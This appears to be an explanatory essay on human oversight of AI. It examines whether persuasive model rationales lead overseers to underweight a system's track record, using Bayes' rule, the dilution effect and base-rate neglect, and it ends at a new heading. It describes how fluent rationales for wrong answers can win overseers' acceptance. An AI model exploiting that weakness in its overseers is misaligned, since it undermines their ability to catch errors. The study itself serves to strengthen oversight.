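# Do persuasive AI explanations crowd out evidence that a system is unreliable?

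## Track records, case rationales and how they should be combined

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person called the overseer decides whether to accept, reject or correct what an AI system produces. The overseer might be a doctor who compares a model's diagnosis with her own reading of a scan, or an engineer who reviews code from an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and mostly on its own. Overseers can seldom redo the work they check. At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to company figures reported in November by The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who receives that much output every day has to judge most of it from evidence about the work.

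An overseer usually has two kinds of evidence about a system. The first is its *track record*, meaning how often it has been right over many cases. She may get this as a number, called a *stated accuracy*, such as "correct in 70% of cases", or she may have formed an impression of it from experience. The second is the *case rationale*, meaning the reasons the system gives for the particular answer in front of her. A chatbot's rationale is typically a few paragraphs of argument, while an image classifier may highlight the parts of the picture that most influenced its answer. Here, "explanation" means the same as "rationale".

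Language models can write fluent and specific reasons for wrong answers as well as for right ones. Such reasons may lead overseers to give a system's track record too little weight, and so to rely on the system too much. This *overreliance* means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or more often than its reliability warrants. Two findings from psychology give grounds for this worry. In the *dilution effect*, irrelevant information added to good evidence makes people's judgments less extreme. In *base-rate neglect*, people give too little weight to how common an outcome is once they have details of the particular case. Experiments can test whether either finding carries over to AI explanations, but interpreting the results requires a standard for how much weight the track record deserves.

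### Which track record?

A track record is a count over a set of past cases, which statisticians call the reference class. The choice of class can change the figure greatly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents complete the research tasks its staff give them. Between 1 August and 18 October, the estimated rate was 79% for watching for problems while a new model trains. It was 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

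Suppose an overseer handles equal numbers of both tasks and knows only the pooled rate, 52%. That rate is 27 points too low for the monitoring reports and 27 points too high for the serving code. Even if she applies it faithfully, she will double-check sound monitoring reports and check faulty serving code too little.

There is also no single correct class to use. OpenAI also sorted tasks by how long they would take a person. In October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. A three-hour piece of serving code therefore belongs to one class with a rate of 46% and another with a rate of 25%, and neither figure is the rate for three-hour pieces of serving code. The overseer could narrow the class until it fits her case, but she would then have fewer cases from which to estimate the rate. A rate of 25% has a standard error (the typical size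 of the error due to chance) of about 2 percentage points over 400 tasks and about 11 percentage points over 16 tasks.

Track records also go out of date. In March the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23%, half of what it was in October, so an overseer who judged the agents in spring might badly underrate them by autumn. But OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and The Rundown AI points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both account for the rise. The cause matters when delegating an unfamiliar kind of job. If the rate rose because staff stopped delegating hopeless tasks, the increase is no evidence that agents can now do them.

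All of these rates measure unaided completion, meaning that the agent finished the task without human intervention. An overseer with finished work in front of her wants to know how often such work is right, which is a different quantity. The two differ partly because work can succeed after a person steps in. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention, so success of any kind was more than twice as common as unaided success. (An automated classifier, itself an agent, judged the outcomes for that report, and the published rates left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.) They also differ because an agent that stops to ask for help has failed to complete the task unaided but has not given anyone a wrong answer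 to accept. Suppose agents complete 25 of 100 serving tasks correctly, ask for help on 40 and hand in faulty code on the remaining 35. The overseer then sees 60 pieces of supposedly finished code, of which 42% are right. The split between requests for help and faulty code is invented, but an overseer would need to ask about a gap like the one between 25% and 42% before using the published rate.

Even a system with one narrow task has several track records. Consider a disease that 5% of patients have, and a model that flags 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. The model is right about 90% of all patients, but only 32% of the patients it flags are sick, because healthy patients are so much more common that it flags 95 of them for every 45 sick ones. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*,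 give the general formula, which combines the model's rates of true and false alarms with the *base rate*, or how common the outcome is in the group the case belongs to. A doctor looking at a flag should start from a 32% chance that the patient is sick, and the stated accuracy of 90%, though true, would mislead her.

### Adding the rationale

Once the overseer has settled on a record, the rationale should move her away from it by an amount that depends on a single number. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, takes a simple form when one works in odds. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so that 40% corresponds to odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The rule is then:

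odds that the answer is right, given the rationale = odds from the track record × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. With any other ratio, the rationale is *diagnostic information*, meaning that it should change the probability of the outcome in question.

Suppose a system is right 40% of the time, and an overseer finds its rationales convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 400 are right, 360 of them with convincing rationales, and 600 are wrong, 480 of them with convincing rationales. A convincing rationale therefore raises the probability that an answer is right from 40% to 360/840, or 43%. Equivalently, it has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises the odds from 0.67 to 0.75.

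So a convincing rationale should raise the overseer's estimate by only three percentage points, however strong an impression it makes. When nearly every answer comes with a convincing rationale, an unconvincing one is more informative. Here, unconvincing rationales accompany 40 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so seeing one should lower the estimate to 25%.

If convincing rationales still accompanied 90% of right answers but only 1% of wrong ones, as might happen with mathematical proofs that the overseer can check, the likelihood ratio would be 90. Of the same 1,000 answers, 360 right ones and 6 wrong ones would come with a convincing rationale, so the probability that such an answer is right would be 98%. The system would be no more reliable overall, but convincing rationales for wrong answers would be harder to produce.

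OpenAI's mathematical releases of October 2026 included both sorts of rationale. On 6 October the company published results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs, which a computer program can verify step by step. The next day, The Rundown AI reports, the company withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A manuscript can read well despite a sign error, but the same error would make a formal proof fail the check. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about.

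It is therefore sometimes correct to let a rationale outweigh the track record. An overseer who saw a verified proof but kept their confidence in the answer at 40%, because the system is usually wrong, would be ignoring excellent evidence. To criticize a rationale's influence, one has to show that it moved the overseer further than its likelihood ratio allows, which requires counting how often convincing reasons accompany wrong answers.

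Consider next an overseer who ignores the record. She starts from even odds and assumes, without having counted, that convincing rationales accompany 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Her likelihood ratio is 9 and she arrives at 90%. If the true rates are 90% and 80%, the correct figure is 43%. Mikhaylova and colleagues identify the tacit assumption of even odds as one of the two typical ways in which people commit base-rate neglect, and they propose that much overreliance is base-rate neglect of this kind. (In their version the hypothesis concerns the case itself, for instance that a job candidate will stay for three years, and the system's suggestion is the evidence. When the hypothesis is that the system's answer is right, the track record takes the place of the base rate.)

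This overseer has made two mistakes, but most of her error comes from overrating the rationale. If she knew the record but kept her opinion of the rationale, she would start from 40%, apply her ratio of 9 and arrive at 86%. If she judged the rationale correctly but did not know the record, she would arrive at 53%. A more prominent accuracy figure on her screen would therefore correct the smaller mistake. The split would differ with other numbers, but the example shows that an overseer who accepts too much has not necessarily forgotten the track record.

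One argument is that rationales should carry no weight. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) treat an explanation as something computed from the features of the case and the model's prediction. They prove that an ideal reasoner who already has both does no better, on average, when she is also given the explanation, because she could have worked out everything in it. By similar reasoning, the prediction is worthless to her if she has everything the model had.

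The result matters less in practice than it might seem to, because no overseer is ideal. A perfect mathematician would learn nothing from a proof, since the truth of a theorem follows from the axioms, yet real mathematicians read proofs. Guo, Ustun and Hullman themselves describe how explanations can help reasoners with limited powers. The result also doesn't apply when a rationale draws on documents that the overseer has never seen. But it does imply that a rationale is valuable only if it gives the overseer information she lacks or helps her find something in the case that she would otherwise have missed, and good prose does not do either by itself.

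### From a probability to a decision

An overseer should accept an answer when her probability that it is right exceeds a threshold, which depends on the value of each outcome. Guo, Ustun and Hullman give the similar example of a doctor who should perform a biopsy when the probability of disease is high enough. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, and rejecting an answer does neither, the threshold is 50%. The overseer should then reject at 40% or 43% and accept at 98%, the figure for the checkable proof. Unfortunately, the mistaken 90% would also lead her to accept.

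Because of thresholds, the rate at which people accept a system's answers need not match the rate at which the system is right. Mikhaylova and colleagues report a widely accepted norm that an expert should rely on a system with 80% accuracy in around 80% of cases. Suppose that the expert's own judgment is right 60% of the time and that nothing helps her tell one case from another. She will be right 76% of the time if she accepts the system's answer in a random 80% of cases and uses her own judgment in the rest, but 80% of the time if she always accepts it. Departing from the system improves her accuracy only when she has some reason to think it is wrong in that particular case.

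In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reject the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept the right answers and refuse the wrong ones, because nobody can do that without knowing the answers. They look only at cases where the person and the system disagree, and define the appropriate level of reliance as the share of those cases in which a rational decision-maker with the same information would side with the system. Under their definition, someone can accept a wrong answer without having relied too much, because accepting it may have been reasonable given what they knew.

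### Crowding out and added persuasion

Rationales can raise acceptance in two ways. In *added persuasion*, a rationale raises acceptance of reliable and unreliable systems alike and leaves the track record's influence unchanged. In *crowding out*, a rationale makes acceptance depend less on the track record. To tell them apart, an experiment needs a system with a good record and one with a bad record, each tested with and without rationales. The acceptance rates below are invented. Pairing the column without rationales with either column to its right gives the four conditions.

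| | Without rationale | With rationale, if it adds persuasion | With rationale, if it crowds out the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good record | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Bad record | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Influence of the record | 30 points | 30 points | 10 points |

Crowding out is a statistical interaction, meaning that the size of one factor's effect depends on another factor. Average acceptance does not reveal it. In the table, rationales raise the average from 45% to 55% under both patterns, so researchers who pooled the two systems could not tell the patterns apart. Neither could researchers who tested only one system. Crowding out can also occur without any change in the average. If rationales lowered acceptance of the good system to 50% and raised acceptance of the bad one to 40%, the average would stay at 45%, but the track record's effect would shrink by two thirds.

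The last row of the table measures influence in percentage points, and the choice of scale affects how the sizes of effects compare. The main alternative is log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where equal distances represent equal multiplications of the odds. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of input, reports the effect of explanations in both odds and percentage points. Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.16 overall (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33). They added 2.1 percentage points when the system combined its advice into one recommendation and 3.8 when it split the advice by kind of input. Multiplying the odds by 1.16 raises a rate of 50% by 3.7 points but a rate of 90% by only 1.3, so unequal gains in points can reflect equal changes in odds.

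The two scales can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose people accept the good system 90% of the time and the bad one 50% of the time, and rationales raise these rates to 97% and 70%. The effect of the track record falls from 40 percentage points to 27, which looks like crowding out. But a good record multiplies the odds of acceptance by 9 without rationales and by about 14 with them, which looks like the reverse.

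Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so log-odds suit questions about how people reason. An overseer who uses the record correctly, but credits every convincing rationale with a likelihood ratio of 9, will give an answer an 86% chance of being correct if the system is right 40% of the time, and a 97% chance if it is right 80% of the time. Her estimates differ by less than 12 points although the records differ by 40, yet her only mistake is about the rationale. Percentage points suit questions about consequences, because they count the faulty answers that get through. A result is most persuasive when the record's influence shrinks on both scales, as it does in the right-hand column of the table, where the ratio between the odds of accepting the good and the bad system falls from 3.5 to 1.5.

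Shrinkage on both scales can still be reasonable. With the checkable proof, the probability that the answer is right is 98% for the system with a 40% record and 99.7% for a system with an 80% record. Both pass any ordinary threshold, so the overseer is right to stop caring which system wrote the proof. With a likelihood ratio of 1.125, the probabilities are 43% and 82%, and the record should matter almost exactly as much as it did before she read the rationale. Crowding out is an error only in cases like the second. To show that an interaction reflects an error, an experimenter therefore also has to measure how informative the rationales were. These calculations also assume that convincing rationales are equally informative from either system, which the experimenter would have to check.

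Sensitivity to a track record also differs from the ability to pick out one system's mistakes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations raised overall reliance, while participants became worse at relying more on correct predictions than on incorrect ones. This result counts against explanations, but it concerns differences between cases. People could lose the ability to pick out a system's mistakes and still trust a good system more than a bad one.

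Finally, an overseer may never have seen the track record. In the table, such overseers would accept the two systems equally often, with or without rationales. There would be no interaction, because the record never influenced them. Guo, Wu and colleagues distinguish this problem from failing to use information one has. People who misjudge how often the AI is correct may lack the information, and developers can supply the system's accuracy on data kept out of its training. If people know the right figure and still choose badly, the problem may be motivation, and the remedies are incentives, better displays or procedures that force people to think before they accept.

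The two problems overlap when the rationale itself hides the record, for example when a long argument pushes the accuracy figure off the bottom of the screen. This is crowding out by the definition above, since the record would have influenced people without the rationale, but a better layout could fix it. Experimenters can find out which problem they have by asking participants afterwards how often the system was right. Participants who can't answer may never have taken in the figure. If they recall the figure correctly but still accepted the bad system's answers, the experimenters have the harder problem.

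## The dilution effect: how irrelevant detail weakens good evidence

People can remember a piece of evidence correctly and still give it less weight once irrelevant details surround it. The best-known demonstrations of this dilution effect come from Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981). *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) recounts one in which participants predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Those who knew only the hours made strong predictions. Those who also learned facts that other people had judged useless for the purpose, such as how many plants the student kept, made more moderate ones. *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members* (Fein and Hilton, 1992) describes another, in which participants expected an engineering student to withstand stronger electric shocks than a music student.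 The difference shrank when they also learned, for instance, that the student was Catholic.

Tetlock and Boettger ran their own version with 160 undergraduates, ten to a condition. Some read only that a student called Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read that he was cheerful, that his friends thought him honest and that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month. At least 80% of the people who rated these extra details beforehand had called them worthless for predicting grades. Participants predicted Robert's grades and were to answer 3.0, roughly the average at their university, if they felt they had no useful information. When they read only the study hours, their predictions lay 0.58 grade points from that average. When they also read the irrelevant details, the distance fell by 45%, to 0.32.

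Nobody knows exactly how well study hours predict grades, so it is unclear whether the loss makes predictions less accurate, even though a worthless fact should change nothing. If people overrate study hours to begin with, the details about tennis might even bring their predictions closer to the truth. To measure the error, an experimenter needs a task with a correct answer.

*The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes such a task, which James Shanteau had already used in 1975. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes without saying which. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. Each bead went back into the box before the next draw. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box. In one condition, the pairs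 were WW, WR and WR, in that order (W for white, R for red).

Each white bead multiplies the odds in favor of the mostly white box by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and each red bead divides them by the same number. If both boxes are equally likely at the start, two white beads raise the odds from 1:1 to 5.44:1, which is a probability of 84.5%. Each later pair has one white and one red bead, which cancel out, so the correct answer stays at 84.5%.

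| Beads so far | Correct probability | Mean judgment |
|---|---|---|
| WW | 84.5% | 69.3% |
| WWWR | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| WWWRWR | 84.5% | 60.6% |

Participants were too cautious in their first judgments, a tendency psychologists call conservatism, and became more cautious still after seeing uninformative beads. By the end, they had moved 45% of the way from their first judgment to 50%, the same proportion as in the grades experiment.

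### Averaging instead of adding

On the log-odds scale, Bayes' rule adds up the evidence, and an uninformative item adds 0. Averaging in a neutral item does change the result, in the way that a mediocre mark lowers a high grade average. Shanteau proposed that people average, and Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, sets out his formula:

judgment = w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ

Each *s* is the value of one item on the judgment scale, and each *w* is that item's weight. The term w₀s₀ stands for a neutral impression people hold before they see any evidence. The weights must add up to 1, so giving any weight to a new item leaves less for the items already there.

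The formula fits the bead judgments closely. Each pair of beads counts equally, and its value is its percentage of white beads, which is 100 for the first pair and 50 for the others. The neutral impression is also 50 and counts 1.59 times as much as a pair, a weight chosen to match the first judgment. The formula gives 69.3, 63.9 and 60.9, within 0.3 points of the actual means. However, three means are a weak test, and other rules whose predictions drift toward 50 would fit nearly as well.

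A sharper test uses evidence that is weak but still favorable. By Bayes' rule, such evidence should always raise confidence, but if people average, it should lower their confidence when it follows stronger evidence. In *Averaging rules and adjustment processes in Bayesian inference*, Lopes (1985) asked students to play a machinist deciding which of two repairs a milling machine needs. A machine needing one repair made 75% of its parts too large, and a machine needing the other made 75% too small. Students saw a sample of ten parts, gave a rating, saw ten more and revised it. A sample with six large parts and four small ones multiplies the odds of the "too large" diagnosis by nine, so it should raise a student's confidence even after a sample with nine large parts and one small one.

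When the weaker sample came first, 92% of the students' revisions went in the right direction, compared with 40% when the stronger one came first. Lopes thinks people shift their current judgment toward whatever the newest item suggests, so the outcome resembles an average even though no one computes one.

Averaging doesn't fully explain dilution, though. In *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), 19 students judged which of two family patriarchs a face resembled. The top and bottom halves of the face were separate blends of the two men's features. Adding a weakly informative half to a strongly informative one made students less accurate than the strong half alone, as averaging predicts. But students did better with two equally weak halves than with one, whereas averaging predicts no benefit from the second. The experimenters concluded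 that people sometimes process the face as a whole and combine its information well, and sometimes sample one half at a time. Shifting the halves apart, which hinders whole-face processing, made dilution worse. Reading a percentage and then several paragraphs of argument is more like seeing the separated halves than the intact face.

### Similarity and typicality

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley thought instead that people predict by similarity, a habit psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. Someone who studies three hours a week resembles the popular image of a failing student, but learning that they also play tennis and keep plants weakens the resemblance, because those details are not part of the image.

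On this view, some irrelevant details should dilute more than others. Fein and Hilton report that in three of their earlier studies, "pseudorelevant" details consistently diluted the influence of stereotypes. These are details that people find useful for many social judgments but not for the one at hand, such as a man's relationship with his parents when the question is how health-conscious he is. Clearly irrelevant details, such as his having bought a notebook before class, had very little effect.

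Their 1992 experiment tested the similarity explanation more directly by asking Democrats and Republicans whether they would vote for a particular candidate. Pseudorelevant details about the candidate did more than clearly irrelevant ones to weaken the link between voters' opinion of his party and their willingness to vote for him. They also made him seem less typical of his party, and the two effects were correlated. The similarity explanation requires this pattern, but the correlation doesn't show which effect caused the other.

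If irrelevant details dilute judgments by making a person seem less typical of a stereotype, then details that fit the stereotype should not dilute them. Peters and Rothbart (2000) tested this idea in two experiments in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. Depending on how typical the details were, they weakened predictions, left them unchanged or strengthened them. The strengthening is hard for the averaging account to explain, because a neutral item can only pull a judgment toward the middle. Its defenders would have to reply that people don't regard typical details as neutral. In a Taiwanese experiment with 78 participants, however, typical details also diluted judgments, and the only details that didn't were both untypical and of little use for judging people in general. That experiment had only about 16 people in each of its five conditions, so it can't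 overturn the American result, but it leaves the role of typicality unsettled.

Shanteau's bead results are also hard to explain by similarity. A sample that is three-quarters white resembles a box that is 70% white more closely than an all-white sample does. If people judged by similarity, their judgments should therefore have risen after the fourth bead, but they fell by five points.

### The assumption that what is said is relevant

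Participants may have been reasonable to take the irrelevant details into account. As the philosopher Paul Grice argued, people in conversation mention things because they matter. A participant who reads that Robert plays tennis may infer that the experimenter had a reason for including it. Tetlock and Boettger themselves raise this possibility and add that a good Bayesian would expect the information to be relevant.

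Igou and Bless tested whether dilution depends on the rules of conversation in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005). Participants judged a product from favorable or unfavorable information, and irrelevant information diluted their judgments as usual. The dilution did not appear when the experimenters warned participants that some of the information might be irrelevant, which gave them reason to doubt that the normal rules of conversation applied. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what social science can teach designers of AI explanations, describes a similar result in which dilution disappeared when participants learned that the details about a person were drawn at random from his history.

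Some of the evidence against this explanation comes from Kemmelmeier's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2004). In three experiments with 259 participants, explicit instructions to distinguish useful items from useless ones did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when participants removed the useless items before making their judgment. People who have just labeled a fact irrelevant can hardly still assume it is relevant, so something besides politeness toward the experimenter must have contributed to the dilution.

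In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) had witnesses, rather than the experimenter, supply the irrelevant details. Participants read about a fatal assault in Paris and rated how likely it was that the defendant had attacked the victim. A reliable witness's testimony that the defendant had threatened the victim raised the average rating from 59 to 66 out of 100. When an unreliable witness added that the defendant took long strides and liked bright colors, the average went from 63 to 61, so the threats had no visible effect. However, courts call witnesses for a reason, and jurors may distrust a prosecution that relies on an unreliable one. In a second study, dilution occurred when the unreliable witness gave the irrelevant testimony, but not when the reliable one did. In the latter condition, though, the unreliable witness reported the threats, and her testimony had lowered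 belief in the defendant's guilt, which left little support for guilt that the irrelevant details could weaken.

*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), the most careful test so far, combines a story with known probabilities. Participants followed a series of thefts with two suspects. Some clues named a suspect, while others described the investigation and named neither. The experimenters had stated how likely each type of clue was if either suspect was guilty, and the clues that named neither were equally likely in both cases. A second group solved the same problem with colored balls drawn from urns, where white balls were the uninformative draws. A third group followed the theft story but, in place of each uninformative clue, saw a message that there was no new information.

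| | Story with empty clues | Urn with white balls | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people changed their estimate after an uninformative item | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average size of the change, in percentage points | 14.2 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Participants whose answers best fit a pattern of returning to 50% | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

The results support both sides. Irrelevant clues weakened the evidence more in a story than in draws from an urn, as one would expect if people search a narrative for relevance. But white balls also changed the judgments of people who knew that such balls were equally likely to be drawn from either urn, even though nobody in that condition was telling them anything.

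The last row also matters for the averaging account because many participants reported exactly 50%, rather than moving partway toward it, even after earlier evidence had strongly favored one suspect. A group mean can hide this pattern. The fall from 69.3% to 64.0% in Shanteau's experiment could mean that everyone moved a little, or that 27% of participants went back to 50% while the rest did not move. The difference matters to someone running a team of overseers because, in the second case, most of the team would use the evidence correctly but a minority would ignore the track record altogether.

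### Accountability enlarges the effect

Tetlock and Boettger found that people used evidence less well when they had to answer for their judgments. Before reading about Robert, half of the participants learned that researchers would later interview them, on tape, about how they had formed their impressions. The other half learned that their answers would remain confidential and that even the experimenter would not know who had given them.

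Irrelevant details moved predictions closer to the average grade, especially among accountable participants. The average distance from that grade fell from 0.58 to 0.32 among confidential participants and from 0.62 to 0.11, a drop of 82%, among accountable ones. The same thing happened in a second task, where participants used an 11-point scale to judge how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. Irrelevant details, such as that the patient had an IQ of 110 and liked telling jokes, reduced the distance from the scale's midpoint from 2.35 to 1.45 for confidential participants and from 2.55 to 0.45 for accountable ones.

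Accountable participants who saw only the study hours were no more moderate than unaccountable ones, and those who got additional relevant evidence made more extreme predictions, so accountability did not simply make people timid. Accountable participants seem to have tried harder to use all the information they had. One reasoned that Robert's failure to date anyone for longer than two months showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another thought that playing sports showed energy, which would help his grades.

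An overseer who must approve a system's answer and defend the decision later has the same motive to find a use for every paragraph of the rationale. Tetlock and Boettger's estimates are rough because each condition had only ten people. Also, someone who expects an interview about the evidence may reasonably think the interviewer wants to hear about all of it. But the result counts against assuming that responsibility alone will make people attend to the best evidence.

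In a second experiment, the Taiwanese researchers compared several ways of getting people to think harder. Some participants expected to explain their judgment to others, some tried to be unbiased, and some had a personal stake, either because the matter touched their values or because of the impression they would make. Others had to consider the opposite of their first conclusion, and only this eliminated dilution. The researchers suggest that considering the opposite gives people another extreme to compare with, so they correct away from the middle. If so, it doesn't work by helping people notice what is irrelevant.

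### How well the effect replicates

*The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) is the largest recent replication, with four studies and 2,535 participants in total. Irrelevant details made judgments of both good and bad people less extreme, and the effect was more robust for bad people. Other work finds related losses outside social judgment. In *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, people became worse at a visual discrimination task as the share of uninformative material grew, although the smallest increase made almost no difference.

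Dilution does not always occur. Albertazzi and colleagues note that LaBella and Koehler (2004) could not reproduce it in an urn task when people revised their estimates step by step. Their participants largely ignored neutral evidence. In *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide*, adding a weak claim to two strong ones did not reduce persuasion on any measure. In a study of mock jurors, remarks about the defendant's character diluted judgments of guilt only when the case contained little relevant evidence.

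The averaging formula could explain the jurors' result. If all items weigh the same, an irrelevant one gets half the weight when it is added to a single piece of evidence, but only a tenth when it is added to nine. A track record shown as one percentage in the corner of a screen would then be much easier to dilute than a detailed history of a system's successes and failures.

### What averaging predicts for AI rationales

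As an invented example, suppose people rate their trust in a system's answer from 0 to 100, where 50 means the answer is as likely to be wrong as right. Based on the track record alone, they give a good system 90 and a bad one 20. Each system then adds a rationale, and people weigh the record and the rationale equally. A rationale that seems neutral counts as 50, and one that people find persuasive counts as 90.

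| | Record alone | With a neutral rationale | With a persuasive rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Bad system | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Gap | 70 | 35 | 35 |

The gap halves in both cases. The rationale adds the same number of points to each system's figure, so subtracting the lower figure from the higher leaves the original gap multiplied by the weight given to the record. If the rationale took a fifth of the weight, the gap would be 56, however persuasive the rationale was. So when people average, the more attention they pay to any rationale, the more it crowds out the record.

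This shrinkage also appears on the log-odds scale. From the record alone, the odds that the good system is right are 36 times those for the bad one. The ratio falls to 4.3 with the neutral rationale and to 7.4 with the persuasive one. An overseer who overrated the rationale but otherwise followed Bayes' rule would leave the ratio at 36, so overrating the rationale and underweighting the record can look alike in percentage points but not in odds.

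An experimenter could separate averaging from overrating even more simply by using rationales that people themselves consider empty. People would not be overrating these rationales, but if they average, their trust in the good system should still fall. A mildly convincing rationale, with a value of 70, should also lower trust, from 90 to 80, just as Lopes's students lost confidence when they saw weaker evidence for what they already believed. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) makes a similar prediction about models that state their reasoning as rules: people should prefer a rule with one strong condition to a rule that adds a weak condition to it. The review bases this prediction on research on other kinds of evidence and does not test it on users of such models.

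Dilution alone is a poor explanation of overreliance because it pulls judgments toward the middle. Empty rationales should make people trust good systems too little as well as bad systems too much. They also may not change any decisions. An overseer who accepts answers above 50 would still reject the bad system's answers when its rating rises from 20 to 35, and still accept the good system's when its rating falls from 90 to 70. The empty rationale would lead her to accept the bad system's answers if her threshold were 30, which might suit work where errors do little harm, and to reject the good system's answers if it were 80.

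Only the persuasive rationale moves the bad system past 50, and it does so because its starting value is 90, which the averaging formula takes as given. Dilution experiments don't show why someone would find a wrong answer's rationale so convincing, because the details they add don't support any answer. Robert's tennis is no reason to expect good or bad grades, whereas a rationale is an argument for one particular answer.

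Another difference is that the good evidence in most of these experiments was a fact about the case, such as Robert's study hours or the threats that a witness overheard, whereas a track record is a statistic about other cases. People may underuse a track record for reasons unrelated to dilution.

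## Why people neglect statistics when a case is described

Kahneman and Tversky ran the best-known study of base-rate neglect (*On the Psychology of Prediction*, 1973). Participants read that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful engineers and lawyers and written a short description of each. For 85 participants, the group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and for the other 86, these numbers were reversed. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

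Some descriptions suited one profession better than the other. Jack, for instance, took no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The description of Dick, a married 30-year-old of high ability whose colleagues liked him, suited both equally well. Participants learned nothing about the last man.

| Estimated probability that the man is an engineer | 30 engineers in 100 | 70 engineers in 100 |
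|---|---|---|
| No description (median) | 30% | 70% |
| Dick (median) | 50% | 50% |
| All five descriptions (mean) | 50% | 55% |

When participants knew nothing about a man, they gave the base rate. The description of Dick gave them no reason to change that answer, but after reading it, participants in both groups typically answered 50%.

The right answer for Jack is hard to determine because nobody knows how much more common his hobbies are among engineers than among lawyers. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, point out that the problem has no Bayesian solution when it sets a base rate against a stereotype. Comparing the two groups avoids this difficulty. The odds of drawing an engineer are 7/3 in one group and 3/7 in the other, so they differ by a factor of 5.44. Any description multiplies both odds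 by the same likelihood ratio, so the factor stays the same. If the group with the lower odds says 50%, the other group should say 84.5%, but its average answer was 55%.

### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Tversky explained this neglect with the representativeness heuristic. When people are asked how likely an outcome is, they instead judge how well the evidence fits it. A base rate affects the likelihood but not the fit, so people neglect it. Nisbett and his colleagues later used the same heuristic to explain dilution.

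To test this, they described a graduate student called Tom W. as orderly, rather mechanical in his writing and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled their typical student, and another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. More than 95% of the second group thought Tom more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although a third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The second group were psychology graduate students who had read that the description came from projective tests, and they expected predictions based on such tests to be right only 23% of the time.

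Another of their experiments comes close to an overseer's situation because it gave participants an accuracy rate. Participants predicted five students' fields of study from brief personality sketches. One group read that students like themselves got 55% of such predictions right, and another read 27%. People should favor the larger fields more when the sketches are less informative, but the rankings from the group given the 27% figure were no closer to the sizes of the fields than the other group's.

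The figure did affect confidence. On average, participants in the first group gave their first choices a 70% chance of being right, and those in the second group gave theirs 56%. Confidence differed by only 14 points when stated accuracy differed by 28, although some participants may have thought they were better than the average student. If the participants had been overseers who accepted predictions they thought more than 50% likely to be right, both groups would have accepted the predictions, including those from a method that was usually wrong.

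Kahneman and Tversky also found that people trust evidence more when it is consistent, even if the consistency makes it less useful. Participants predicted students' grades from two pairs of aptitude tests and were told that all the tests predicted performance equally well. In one pair the scores were highly correlated, so the second score largely repeated the first. Participants were more confident with this pair, although the uncorrelated pair allows better predictions. An AI system's rationale may create the same misplaced confidence. Its paragraphs usually agree because one model wrote them all to support one answer, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

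### When people do use base rates

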